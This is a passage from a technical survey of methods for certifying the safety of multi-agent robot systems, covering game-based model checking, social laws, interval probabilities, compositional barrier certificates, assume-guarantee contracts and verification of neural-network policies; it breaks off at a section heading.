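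Some games have a value that no strategy attains. If the player never slips, they can win with probability at least 1 − ε by running with a small probability ε in each round. The value is therefore 1, but no strategy wins with probability 1.

### Writing the question

When a model has no choices left, Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues ask for "the probability of a failure occurring" with a query that begins `P=?`. For a Markov decision process the query begins `Pmax=?` or `Pmin=?`, since the answer depends on the choices. A game also needs a statement of who is on which side. In PRISM-games, the extension of the PRISM model checker to games, the user lists a coalition in double angle brackets. PRISM-games' *Property Specification* includes this example:

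`<<4,5>> P>=0.95 [ F<=100 "end" ]`

It means that players 4 and 5 can ensure that the system reaches an "end" state within 100 steps with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other players do. `F` stands for "eventually". Writing `max=?` in place of `>=0.95` asks for the highest probability that the two can guarantee. Queries for the warehouse could look like this:

| Query | Reading |
|---|---|
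| `<<r1>> Pmax=? [ !"crash1" U "goal1" ]` | The highest probability of reaching its goal without first crashing that robot 1 can guarantee, whatever the others do |
| `<<r1>> Pmin=? [ F "crash1" ]` | The lowest crash probability to which robot 1 can hold itself, whatever the others do |
| `<<>> P<=0.02 [ F "crash1" ]` | Whatever every player does, robot 1 crashes with probability at most 0.02 |

The direction is easy to get wrong. One comment in the PRISM-games documentation itself describes a `Pmin` query as a maximum.

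A query that begins `<<r1>>` overstates what a decentralised robot can achieve, because it lets the robot base its choices on the whole state, which the robot cannot see. It is safer to build the installed policies into the model, with each robot's action depending only on its own observations, and to use the empty coalition `<<>>` in the query. The analysis then assumes the worst case for all remaining choices.

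The maximum measure is the largest value returned by running one such query per agent. The sum measure needs only one query, which finds the highest expected value of a running total of all agents' costs. When the costs are failure probabilities, each state must also record which agents have already failed, so that no agent's failure is counted twice. This can double the number of states for each agent added.

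### The worst agent under a social law

Modelling the other robots as a coalition that may do anything is often too pessimistic, because they have their own tasks. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* limits the coalition, as described earlier, to actions that are optimal for each agent's own task. A social law is a restriction on what agents may do, such as "move only clockwise", and the method measures how well agents do when everyone obeys the law and otherwise plans as if alone. For each agent i, E_i is the expected reward it would earn if all the others followed a default policy, such as standing still. Computing E_i also gives the agent's optimal actions in every state. F_i is the agent's reward in its worst-case decision process, where all the agents, including i, choose jointly from their lists of optimal actions. The system's score is the smallest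 ratio, α* = min_i F_i/E_i.

The lists are enough because choices in different states are independent. Any policy that always picks a listed action is optimal for the agent that uses it. The method assumes that agents act optimally even in states they would never normally reach.

Suppose one robot earns 10 alone and 8 in the worst case, while another earns 4 alone and 2 in the worst case. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, so α* is 0.5. Both robots lose 2 units, but the second determines α* because it loses a larger share of what it earns alone. In the notation used so far, the agent cost is the lost share of reward, 1 − u_i(w)/E_i, where u_i(w) is agent i's reward and a scenario w is a combination of optimal policies. The maximum measure is then 1 − α*.

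In the simplest case, two agents in opposite corners of a four-cell square must swap places. Clockwise and anticlockwise routes are both optimal. If one agent goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they meet in the same corner, so the worst case is a collision and α* is 0. A law that permits only clockwise moves prevents this collision and raises α* to 1.

The experiments use two agents on grids two cells wide and of varying length, with a cost of 1 per step and 100 for a collision. For costs too, a score of 1 means that an agent does as well as it would alone. When moves never fail, agents that keep to separate lanes score 1. Agents that swap corners score poorly because many routes are equally short and the agents collide in the worst combination, but the clockwise law raises their score to 1. When moves can fail, no scenario scores 1.

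A law with a high score α* can still be a poor one, because an agent can count on α* times E_i, and the law may lower E_i. In a version where fast moves can slip and slow moves cannot, a law that forces everyone to go slowly often restores a score of 1 but lowers E_i, because each slow step carries a larger penalty. Forcing everyone to go slowly helped when agents drove in opposite lanes. When they swapped corners under the clockwise law, it helped on short grids and did harm on long ones.

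The method needs every optimal action, whereas reinforcement learning usually finds only one optimal policy. If the values are approximate but have error bounds, the analyst can list every action that might be optimal, and the result is a lower bound on α*. The certificate still does not cover an agent that chooses actions slightly worse than those on its list. The paper suggests adding near-optimal actions to the lists, which would cover such agents but lower the score.

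### Totals and equilibria

PRISM-games can also evaluate the total of two objectives:

`<<p1:p2>>max=? ( P[ F "goal1" ] + P[ F "goal2" ] )`

The colon separates two players or coalitions, each with its own goal. The program searches for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Among these it selects a social-welfare equilibrium, which has the highest total. For costs, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a social-cost equilibrium, which has the lowest total.

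The result is the agents' best total in any equilibrium, so it differs from the sum measure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a stag-hunt game in which one player faces a coalition of two. If nobody cooperates, the two sides receive 2 and 4. If everybody does, they receive 6 and 9. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the query returns the total of 15, although the agents could just as stably end up with a total of 6. The query may be enough for an analyst who expects the agents to coordinate, but a worst-case analysis should use the single running total described earlier.

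### Uncertain probabilities

He and Parker extend both kinds of query to models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. Before solving the matrix game at a state, the program computes which probabilities nature would choose for each joint action.

Suppose a move leads to success (worth 1), another attempt (worth 0.5) or a crash (worth 0), with estimated probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, each uncertain by ±0.05. The worst-case calculation first sets every probability to its lower limit, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.05, which leaves 0.15 to distribute. The crash is the worst outcome, so it receives 0.10 and reaches its upper limit of 0.15. The remaining 0.05 goes to the next worst outcome, another attempt, which rises to 0.20. The move's expected value is then 0.75, compared with 0.80 under the estimated probabilities. This greedy rule always finds the minimum expected value,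 and most of the computation is sorting the outcomes by value.

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, nature joins the opponent. The value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players, as He and Parker prove, so the program needs to solve nature's problem only once for each joint action in each round.

Nature may choose different probabilities for every state and joint action, and at every step if there is a deadline. If the true slip rate is a single unknown number for the whole floor, this freedom makes the bound conservative.

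With two separate objectives, nature opposes both players by minimising their total, and a new difficulty appears. He and Parker show it with a one-move game in which each player picks A or B, and p is an unknown probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 picks B | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

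If both players pick B, their total payoff is 1 + p, so nature minimises it by setting p to 0.2, which gives them 0.4 and 0.8. Neither player gains by switching at this value, since player 1 would drop to 0.2 and player 2 to 0.7. However, p = 0.2 is the worst case only for player 1. Player 2's worst case is p = 0.4, where B gives player 2 0.6 and switching to A would give 0.7, so the pair of strategies is not stable under every permitted p.

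The individual worst payoffs, 0.4 and 0.6, add up to 1.0, but the worst total is 1.2 because, as with the robots' minutes of help, no single scenario is worst for both.

The program must therefore check each candidate by computing the most that either player could gain by deviating, with the probabilities now set to favour the deviation. It discards the candidate if this gain exceeds a small tolerance. In the example, B and B fails this test and A and A passes.

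Sometimes every candidate equilibrium is ruled out. Suppose a player chooses between two actions whose success probabilities lie in overlapping intervals. Whichever action the player chooses, some permitted values make the other one better, so no strategy is best under all of them. This also happened in one of He and Parker's benchmarks, where two robots minimise their expected costs on the way to their goals. The analyst then gets no equilibrium value, although worst-case queries against a hostile opponent still have answers.

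### Running times

He and Parker took existing benchmark games, made every probability other than 0 and 1 uncertain by a small amount (±0.01 in most of them), and ran the exact and interval versions on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory and a limit of two hours. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Benchmark | Type | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha, a protocol for sharing a channel | Zero-sum | 2,237,981 | 4,670 | 4,261 |
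| User-centric network | Zero-sum | 104,897 | 3,526 | 3,729 |
| Two robots, 12×12 grid | Zero-sum | 20,450 | 16 | 32 |
| Aloha with a deadline | Equilibrium | 413,035 | 4 | 3,306 |
| Two robots, 12×12 grid, 12 steps | Equilibrium | 20,450 | 8.55 | 2,896 |

For zero-sum games, using intervals at most about doubled the running time. The largest Aloha model ran faster with them because the values converged in fewer iterations. The number of actions affected the running time more than the number of states did. The user-centric network has up to 16 actions on one side and 8 on the other, and its two largest versions exceeded the limit. The Aloha model is much larger, but in most of its states the players have almost no choices to make.

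Equilibria take far longer to compute. The largest such model solved within two hours had about 0.4 million states. The robot benchmark took 12 rounds with or without intervals, so the increase from 8.55 to 2,896 seconds comes entirely from extra work within each round, where the program must list the equilibria at every state and test each one.

In the same benchmark, the sum of the two robots' probabilities of reaching their goals in time without a crash fell from 0.49 to 0.40, out of a possible 2. Both totals are below the 0.52 that the first robot alone can guarantee in the zero-sum results for the same grid and deadline. An equilibrium never gives a player less than it can guarantee, so the two benchmarks presumably differ in some modelling detail, and comparing their values directly could mislead.

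The computation is exact when there is a deadline. Without one, He and Parker stop when successive values barely change, and they acknowledge that this gives no bound on the error.

Their implementation handles only two players. This matters little for the maximum measure, because the analyst can set each agent in turn against a coalition of all the others, but it is a restriction for equilibria. For example, three robots with separate goals have to be grouped into two players, so two of the robots must act as one player with a single objective. Robots without a central controller may be unable to do this.

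### Constraining agents that learn

The exact methods need a finite model of manageable size, but robots that learn by trial and error usually operate in a world too detailed to model this way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, Riley, Calinescu and colleagues first verify a simplified model, then let the agents learn within the limits of the verified policy.

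Their example has two robots patrolling six rooms of a nuclear plant. The robots must visit every room at least three times without draining their batteries, and one room is so radioactive that they need to share the visits to it. The simplified model records where each robot is, how often the robots have visited each room, and how much battery each move uses. Each trip through the radioactive room adds between 0.03 and 0.07 to the risk of damage, depending on the doors used. PRISM then searches for a policy that completes the patrol with probability at least 0.8, keeps the batteries above 0.35 and keeps the total risk at or below 0.20. This policy divides the rooms between the robots. The robots then learn in a more realistic simulator, where they may choose only actions consistent with that division.

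Over 200 learning episodes, the constrained robots stayed within the battery and risk limits. The unconstrained robots needed more than 150 episodes before they reliably completed the patrol, and their final policy had the lowest possible radiation risk but broke the battery limit.

PRISM's guarantee applies to the simplified model, and Riley and colleagues warn that it may not hold if that model leaves out something important. The estimates of battery use are conservative because they are based on the longest distance between two places. The estimates of radiation risk are less conservative because they are based on the average time a robot spends in the room. A robot that learns a slow path through the room, or gets stuck there, receives more radiation than was modelled, and the proof sets no limit on the excess.

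The risk limit also does not require the robots to share the trips, because it applies to their total risk. Three trips at 0.03 add up to 0.09 whether the robots share them or one robot makes all three. A separate limit for each robot, which is a maximum measure, would express the requirement to share. The evidence for the policies that the robots actually learned is the 200 simulated episodes, which test the policies but do not certify them.

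## How do certificates for single agents combine into one for the system?

A model checker explores the joint model state by state, which becomes impossible when there are too many agents or when positions and speeds vary continuously. Compositional verification avoids the joint model by proving a property of each agent separately, then showing that these properties together imply a bound for the system. The second step is harder because agents influence each other. For example, a robot that is safe on an empty floor may not be safe when two others keep forcing it to swerve.

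### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state of a system a non-negative number. B is low in the states where the system may start and high in unsafe states, and its expected growth from one step to the next is limited. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) contrasts barrier certificates, which don't require dividing the state space into cells, with methods that do, where the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

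Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions. With a constant decay factor κ < 1, they are:

- B(x) ≤ η for every initial state x.
- B(x) ≥ β for every unsafe state x, where β > η.
- E[B(next state)] ≤ max{κ·B(x), c} for every state x, where c ≥ 0 allows for noise.

Suppose first that c = 0, so that B never rises in expectation. Let p be the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe, and stop each run if it does. The expected value of B is still at most η. It is also at least pβ, because B is at least β in the runs that became unsafe and at least 0 in all the others. Hence pβ ≤ η, so p is at most η/β.

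For example, suppose a drone is meant to hover at a fixed point, and let B be the square of its distance from that point in metres. If the drone starts within 10 centimetres of the point and is unsafe at 1 metre, then η = 0.01 and β = 1. If its controller keeps the expected value of B from rising, the chance that the drone ever drifts a metre away is at most 1 per cent.

Wind usually makes c = 0 unattainable, since a drone exactly at its point can only move away. With c > 0, the bound covers a limited number of steps T. If β ≥ c/(1 − κ), the probability of becoming unsafe within T steps is at most

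1 − (1 − η/β)(1 − c/β)^T

With c = 0.002, the drone's bound is about 10 per cent for 50 steps and 87 per cent for 1,000.

An analyst can search for a certificate by restricting B to polynomials and looking for coefficients that turn each condition into a sum of squares, which can't be negative. Alternatively, the analyst can propose a candidate, use a solver to look for a state that violates a condition, and use that state to improve the next candidate. Both searches become intractable for large systems, so researchers build B from smaller certificates. A failed search doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because a certificate of another form may exist.

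### Adding certificates or taking the largest

Let b_i be the current value of agent i's own certificate. Its growth condition needs extra terms for the other agents' influence. If the influences add up, the condition is

E[b_i at the next step] ≤ Σ_j g_ij b_j + c_i

where the gain g_ij measures how strongly agent j affects agent i, and g_ii is the share of its own value that agent i carries over. The system certificate is a weighted sum, B = Σ_i a_i b_i. Its expected value shrinks, apart from the noise terms, if Σ_i a_i g_ij < a_j for every agent j. In words, the weighted effect that one unit of b_j has on all the agents must be less than the weight of that unit.

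Positive weights with this property exist exactly when the matrix of gains has a spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it gives the factor by which each round of influence multiplies the values in the long run. Solving the linear equations a_j = 1 + Σ_i a_i g_ij gives one valid choice of weights. Each weight a_j is then the total effect over time of one unit of b_j, including the unit itself.

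The other form assumes that only the strongest influence counts:

E[b_i at the next step] ≤ max{γ_i1(b_1), …, γ_in(b_n), c_i}

Here each γ_ij is an increasing function, not necessarily linear. When each function multiplies its input by a constant γ_ij, the system certificate is the scaled maximum B = max_i b_i/s_i, where the scales must satisfy γ_ij s_j < s_i for every pair. Such scales exist if and only if the product of the gains around every cycle of agents is below 1. The condition is necessary because multiplying the inequalities around a cycle cancels the scales. For non-linear gains, applying the functions in turn around any cycle must always give a value below the starting one.

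These requirements are called small-gain conditions, and they allow individual gains above 1. Suppose that agent 1 affects agent 2 with a gain of 2, agent 2 affects agent 1 with a gain of 0.3, and neither carries over its own value. The product of the gains around the cycle is 0.6, and the scales s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 2.5 work. The sum condition also holds, since the spectral radius is √0.6, or about 0.77.

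With three agents, the two conditions can give different results. Suppose each agent affects both of the others with a gain of 0.6, again with no carry-over. The gains multiply to 0.36 around a cycle of two agents and 0.216 around a cycle of three, both below 1, so the maximum form holds. The spectral radius is 1.2, above 1, so the sum form fails for every choice of weights. If all the values start at 1 and influences add up, each agent can reach 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 after one step and 1.44 after two. If only the stronger influence counts, the values fall to 0.6 and then 0.36.

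A gain of 0.6 means something different in each form, so this does not make the maximum form more permissive for the same agents. If influences add up, an agent's next value can be 0.6 times the sum of the other two agents' values, which is at most 1.2 times the larger one. The gain for the maximum form is then 1.2, the cycle products are 1.44 and 1.728, and that form fails too. With additive gains, three mutually linked agents need gains below 0.5 to pass, and 1,000 need gains below about 0.001.

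Carry-over and noise make the conversion worse. Anand and colleagues search for certificates with an additive condition, then convert it. Suppose an agent carries over half its own value and has an additive gain of 0.1 and a noise constant c. With one setting of their formula, the carry-over becomes 0.9, the gain 0.56 and the noise constant 22.5c. Another setting lowers the gain to 0.30 but multiplies the noise constant by about 300. The noise constant reduces the guaranteed probability of safety at every step, so passing the small-gain test this way can leave a useless bound.

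The main advantage of the maximum form is that it allows non-linear gains. Suppose one agent's influence on a second is γ(s) = s² and the second's influence on the first is (√s)/2. Composing the two functions gives s/4 in one order and s/2 in the other. Both are less than s for every s > 0, so the condition holds. The sum form could not handle this pair without limiting the range of s, because no straight line through zero lies above s² for every s. Anand and colleagues call sum-type conditions conservative because they require subsystems to behave almost linearly.

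Checking the sum condition takes one eigenvalue calculation. If the gains are constant, the maximum condition can be checked by taking logarithms and running a standard shortest-path algorithm, which detects any cycle whose gains multiply to more than 1. This avoids listing the cycles, which already number more than 1.1 million for ten mutually linked agents. There is no such general shortcut for non-linear gains, although the condition holds automatically if every influence is weaker than the value that causes it.

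### Random noise and the maximum

Noise causes no difficulty for the sum, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. But the expectation of a maximum can be larger than the maximum of the expectations, as the earlier example of two robots and a coin showed. Limiting each agent's expected growth therefore does not limit the expected growth of the scaled maximum, so the stochastic version of the maximum needs an extra condition.

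Anand and colleagues require the largest of the inverse scaling functions to be concave so that they can apply Jensen's inequality, by which the expected value of a concave function is at most the function's value at the expected value. This is probably not enough, because their condition concerns functions of one number, whereas the system certificate is the maximum of several random numbers. Jensen's inequality is reversed for a maximum, so the expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values. For example, equal constant scales satisfy the concavity condition, but two certificates that behaved like the costs in the coin example would have an expected maximum twice the expected value of either one.

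The paper's main example is a circular building with 1,000 rooms, each with a heater and each exchanging heat with its two neighbours. The temperature outside is −15 °C. The rooms start between 19.5 and 20 °C and should stay between 17 and 23 °C for ten time steps. A quadratic certificate for one room, computed in about 10 seconds, has η = 0.13, β = 4.4 and c = 0.0139. The gains are 0.99 from the room itself and 0.998 from its neighbours, so the product around every cycle is below 1, as required, however many rooms there are. The resulting bound on the probability of failure is 0.054, so the probability of success is at least 0.946, which the paper rounds up to 0.95.

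That bound would be the same for ten rooms or a million. But if the rooms' disturbances are independent and each room has some chance of leaving the range, the chance that at least one leaves must approach 1 as rooms are added, so no fixed bound below 1 can hold for every number of rooms. Therefore, 0.95 should not count as a certificate that all 1,000 rooms stay in range.

The paper also uses an unusual definition of "unsafe". It combines the agents' individual unsafe sets so that the system is unsafe only when every room is too cold or every room is too hot. This is much rarer than one room leaving the range, and 0.054 may well be far above the true probability of the system being unsafe. For the warehouse, the corresponding event would be all the robots crashing at once.

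The same certificates can give different bounds for the two events. Suppose three agents each have a certificate that starts at 0.02 or less and is at least 1 when the agent is unsafe, and the sum of the certificates never rises in expectation. The sum starts at 0.06 or less, and is at least 1 if any agent is unsafe and at least 3 if all of them are. The chance that any agent ever becomes unsafe is at most 6 per cent, and the chance that all three are ever unsafe together is at most 2 per cent. When the agent cost is a violation probability, the 6 per cent also bounds the maximum measure, and n times that figure bounds the sum measure, because the sum is at most n times the maximum.

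With 1,000 rooms, the sum form is sound but gives no useful information about a single failure, because the total can start at 130, while one room outside the range guarantees a total of only 4.4. An analyst who can put firm limits on the disturbances can do better by moving them from the random part of the model into the scenario. The maximum then causes no trouble, because the worst case of a maximum is exactly the maximum of the worst cases.

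### Couplings that cancel

Small-gain conditions depend only on the size of an influence. *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems* (Anand, Lavaei and Zamani, 2021) uses dissipativity, which also accounts for the influence's direction. Each agent i receives an influence w_i from the others and sends them an output y_i. The expected change in its certificate must not exceed a quadratic function of w_i and y_i, called its supply rate. If the agents' supply rates sum to zero or less for all possible outputs, the unweighted sum of their certificates never rises in expectation and is a barrier certificate for the system.

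Suppose two agents have supply rates w_1y_1 and w_2y_2 and are connected so that w_1 = k·y_2 and w_2 = −k·y_1. The supply rates then sum to k·y_1y_2 − k·y_1y_2 = 0 for any k, because one agent gains what the other loses. A small-gain test, which uses only the size k of each influence, would reject the pair once k is large enough. Connections with this pattern are called skew-symmetric, and the dissipativity condition can hold for them regardless of the number of agents or the strength of their coupling.

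For a general network, the condition becomes a linear matrix inequality, which requires a certain matrix to have no positive eigenvalues. The computation needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of agents, though for some sparse networks it grows only linearly. A certificate without a noise constant gives a bound for unlimited time, but such a certificate may not exist. Allowing a constant limits the time over which the bound holds.

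Analysts have usually chosen the agents' certificates first and checked the composition condition afterwards. This gives weaker results because the best certificate for one agent alone may be bad for the network. Say a robot has two valid certificates, one with a starting value of 0.01 and a gain of 1.2, the other with a starting value of 0.03 and a gain of 0.4. The first gives a better bound for the robot alone, but when two such robots affect each other, it gives a cycle product of 1.44 and fails, while the second gives 0.16 and passes. An analyst who had already chosen the first would have to start again, or might wrongly conclude that the system can't be certified.

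Anand and colleagues therefore use an optimisation method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), to search for the certificates and check the composition together. Each agent first finds the valid certificate closest to a proposed supply rate and starting value. If the results satisfy the system condition, the search ends. Otherwise, a central step computes the nearest proposals that satisfy it, the program records the remaining disagreement, and the agents try again. The central step happens at design time, so the finished controllers can still run separately. Anand and colleagues apply the method to a ring of 300 rooms.

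Each controller in these methods knows its own agent's exact state. Jahanshahi, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *Compositional Construction of Safety Controllers for Networks of Continuous-Space POMDPs*, replace this knowledge with an estimate computed from noisy measurements. Their certificate is a function of both the true state and the estimate. The controller must choose its action from the estimate alone, and the growth condition must hold for every true state. Using estimates suits a decentralised system better, but the condition is severe because the same action has to satisfy it even when the estimate is badly wrong. In a second version, the certificate depends only on the estimate, and the analyst separately bounds the probability that the estimate is ever off by more than a set distance.

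None of these constructions applies directly to collisions, because an unsafe set for one robot cannot express being too close to another. Garg and colleagues call such properties global.

### Assumptions and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract describes permitted behaviour instead of a numerical gain. It states what an agent assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. At a warehouse junction, robot 1 might guarantee to stay out while robot 2 is inside, assuming that robot 2 stays out while robot 1 is inside. The analyst checks each robot against its own contract without building a joint model.

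Circular reasoning is the obvious danger. Suppose each robot guarantees that it will eventually cross the junction, assuming that the other eventually does. A robot that waits for the other to go first fulfils this contract. If both wait, neither ever crosses, but neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption is false.

Contracts avoid this problem if they contain only safety properties, which are always violated at a definite step. If no robot has broken its guarantee so far, every assumption still holds, so no robot breaks its guarantee at the next step. By induction, none ever does. The argument also requires that robots do not react to each other within a single step, because if they did, there would be no first violation.

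*Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) builds on this argument. In its contracts, the guarantees of the other agents must together imply each agent's assumption. An agent's outputs cannot make its own assumption false, which would release it from its guarantee, and the other agents cannot make it break that guarantee.

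Their contracts, first released in December 2024, also handle degrees of success. Each agent has its own task, scored between 0 and 1, and all the agents share a safety requirement. In one example, two vehicles deliver goods to a building site and a third provides video. Each vehicle's own task has a weight of 1/6, and the shared duty to answer calls has a weight of 1/2. If calls and bad weather never stop, the best achievable total is 5/6, which the vehicles can reach in three ways. Both delivery vehicles can travel in bad weather and each score 1/2 on their own tasks, or either one can take all the calls and score 0 while the other scores 1.

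The contract lists which of these divisions the agents may use. If an agent's cost is 1 minus its score, the total cost is always 1, but the largest individual cost is 0.5 when the vehicles share it equally and 1 when one vehicle bears it all. A designer who cares about the largest cost can therefore choose to permit only the equal division. The contract's requirements also vary with conditions. In good weather it requires a total score of 1, which is stricter than an ordinary worst-case guarantee that would accept 5/6 every time.

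Dewes and Dimitrova prove that a system whose agents satisfy such a contract achieves the best possible score for every sequence of outside events. They also prove that every system that achieves this has a suitable contract. But the contract in their proof describes each agent's complete behaviour, so it saves no work. A useful contract has to leave details out, and the designer has to find one. If an agent fails its contract, the system may still achieve the best possible score.

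They compared contract checking with direct verification of the whole system on a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes. These are four of the six benchmarks, with times in seconds:

| Benchmark | Agents | Contract check | Recheck after changing one agent | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 | 24 | Over 1,800 |
| Collaborative tasks | 4 | 50 | 4 | 34 |
| Collaborative tasks, larger version | 6 | 156 | 13 | 289 |
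| Robots helping each other | 5 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 9.1 |

Contracts are slower on small problems because the program has to handle more automata, though each is smaller. Contracts save the most time when an engineer changes one agent, since only that agent needs to be checked again. In this model every agent sees all the outputs of the others, so the results do not apply directly to robots with a limited view.

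### Agents linked only by a shared task

Composition is easier when agents do not affect each other's movements. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, study agents that have separate dynamics and independent disturbances and share only a task. They approximate each agent by a finite model with a known error. They represent the success probability as a sum of products, in which each factor depends on one agent's state, instead of storing a value for every joint state. For three agents with 100 states each, a full table has a million entries, while each product needs only 300 numbers. The method accounts for the approximation errors, so the result is still a lower bound on the probability of success and gives an upper bound on the probability of failure.

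DECIDE, a method introduced by Calinescu, Gerasimou and Banks (2015), in *Self-Adaptive Software with Decentralised Control Loops*, lets the agents divide up a shared task while they are running. Its test case is a team of underwater vehicles that must together take at least 1,000 accurate measurements a minute, keep sensors running on at least two vehicles, and use as little energy as possible. Each vehicle runs a probabilistic model checker on a model of itself and produces a capability summary, a short list of what it can deliver. This is the summary for a vehicle with two sensors:

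| Sensors in use | Accurate measurements per minute | Energy in joules |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| First | 94 | 435 |
| Second | 193 | 535 |
| Both | 279 | 984 |

These are worst-case figures over a range of sensor speeds that covers the actual speeds with probability 0.95. The figure for both sensors is below 94 + 193 = 287, because covering both speeds at once requires wider ranges.

The vehicles exchange summaries, and each one solves the same optimisation problem with the same deterministic method, so they all reach the same division of labour without a leader. If four vehicles each had the summary above, three would run both sensors and the fourth would run only the second. They would take 1,030 measurements and use 3,487 joules, compared with 3,936 if all four ran both sensors. After that, each vehicle checks only that it can keep its own agreement, adjusting its speed and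 sensors if necessary. If it no longer can, it sends out a new summary and the team divides the task again.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that the system meets its requirements if every vehicle keeps its agreement. The confidence level of 0.95 applies to each vehicle separately. By the union bound, the probability that three vehicles are all within their expected ranges is at least 0.85, but for 32 vehicles the same calculation gives no useful bound. A vehicle outside its range does not necessarily cause a failure, because the team can adapt. In the simulations, when each vehicle checked itself every 5 seconds, the team recovered from failed sensors and lost vehicles within 5.8 seconds, though the requirements may go unmet during that time.

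Dividing the task took less than 200 milliseconds for teams of up to 32 vehicles. A central controller that verified the joint model needed more than 4,200 seconds for two vehicles and, by the paper's estimate, would need 983.5 days for three. Because DECIDE is conservative, with three vehicles it used 18 to 21 per cent more energy than an ideal system whose sensors never varied in speed, and energy use was highest at the highest confidence level.

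## What can be certified when the agents are neural networks?

The methods so far start from a description of each agent that a solver can handle, such as a finite model, a polynomial or a contract. A robot that learned its policy by trial and error instead has a neural network, which uses thousands of numerical weights to turn sensor readings into an action. The network is still a definite function, so an analyst can try to compute every action it might output. If the network is too large for that, the analyst can feed it many noisy copies of an observation and draw a statistical conclusion from the outputs.

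### Computing everything the networks can do

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify teams of neural agents over several time steps against requirements such as "always stay upright", written in linear temporal logic (LTL). Each agent's network takes in the agent's own observation and a memory, a list of numbers stored at the previous step, and outputs an action and a new memory. The environment may respond in any way within a stated set, but the responses have no probabilities. The method can therefore cover the worst wind in that set, for example, but cannot give the probability of a crash.

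Every part of the model must be piecewise linear, or made up of finitely many straight pieces. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, meet this condition. Most physics is not piecewise linear, so the experiments use piecewise-linear approximations, and the results hold for those approximations.

The faster of their two methods is bound propagation through time. It computes the lowest and highest value that each number in the system can take after one step, then uses those ranges as the starting point for the next step. In the paper's small example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and a memory z that starts at 0. At each step

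z_new = ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z_old )

The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so the method bounds the rise in z at 1 per step. It can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. z actually stays at 0, because the first term can never exceed the second. The ranges don't account for both terms depending on the same inputs, and the resulting error grows with every step.

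The exact method is mixed-integer linear programming. It represents each ReLU unit as a switch that is on or off, and a solver searches the combinations of switch settings for the worst case. In the example, it finds that z stays at 0. But each unit needs a new switch for every time step, and each switch doubles the number of combinations. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use the fast bounds to settle some switches in advance. For instance, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the unit with that input is always on.

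The program answers "true", "false" or "unknown", but getting a worst-case measure from it should take little extra work. To check a limit, the solver finds the largest value a quantity can reach and compares it with the limit. If that quantity is the margin by which an agent breaks a rule, the largest value is the agent's worst cost. As with model-checking queries, the maximum measure takes one run per agent, and the sum measure takes a single run on the total.

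Running time is the main obstacle. In a simulated moon landing with wind, checking the lander's tilt took at most 0.1 seconds at the first step but 396 to 553 seconds at the tenth, which was still roughly a quarter of the time that integer programming needed without the fast bounds. In another experiment, where two or four agents spread out to cover landmarks, the running time grew almost exponentially over nine steps, even though the agents' networks had only two layers of 8 units. The verdicts from that experiment are hard to use because the first agent supposedly meets the stricter of two requirements (staying at a landmark) but fails the looser one (visiting a landmark regularly). This is impossible under the printed formulas, so the labels are probably swapped.

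For requirements with no time limit, Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every case. The program can still prove that a system is safe forever if it finds a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that the system never leaves. In this way, it proved in under 12 seconds that one network keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. For another network, it ran out of time after 10,000 seconds on two of the four angle limits.

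### Smoothing a policy with noise

Randomised smoothing scales better because it never looks inside the network. At each decision, the program adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and picks the action that comes up most often. This procedure is the smoothed policy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019, for classifiers, that the commonest output stays the same if the input shifts by any distance up to

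R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most likely output, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the second most likely. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

The formula for R follows from the worst-case effect of shifting the observation. A shift of distance r moves all its noisy copies by r, which at worst lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by r/σ each. These two values become equal at r = R, so the most common action cannot change when r < R. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.128.

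The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, so the robot has to run its network on thousands of noisy copies of its observation before every decision. It also guarantees only that a small sensor error will not change the action, which may itself be unsafe, such as driving into a wall.

### From one agent's radius to the team's

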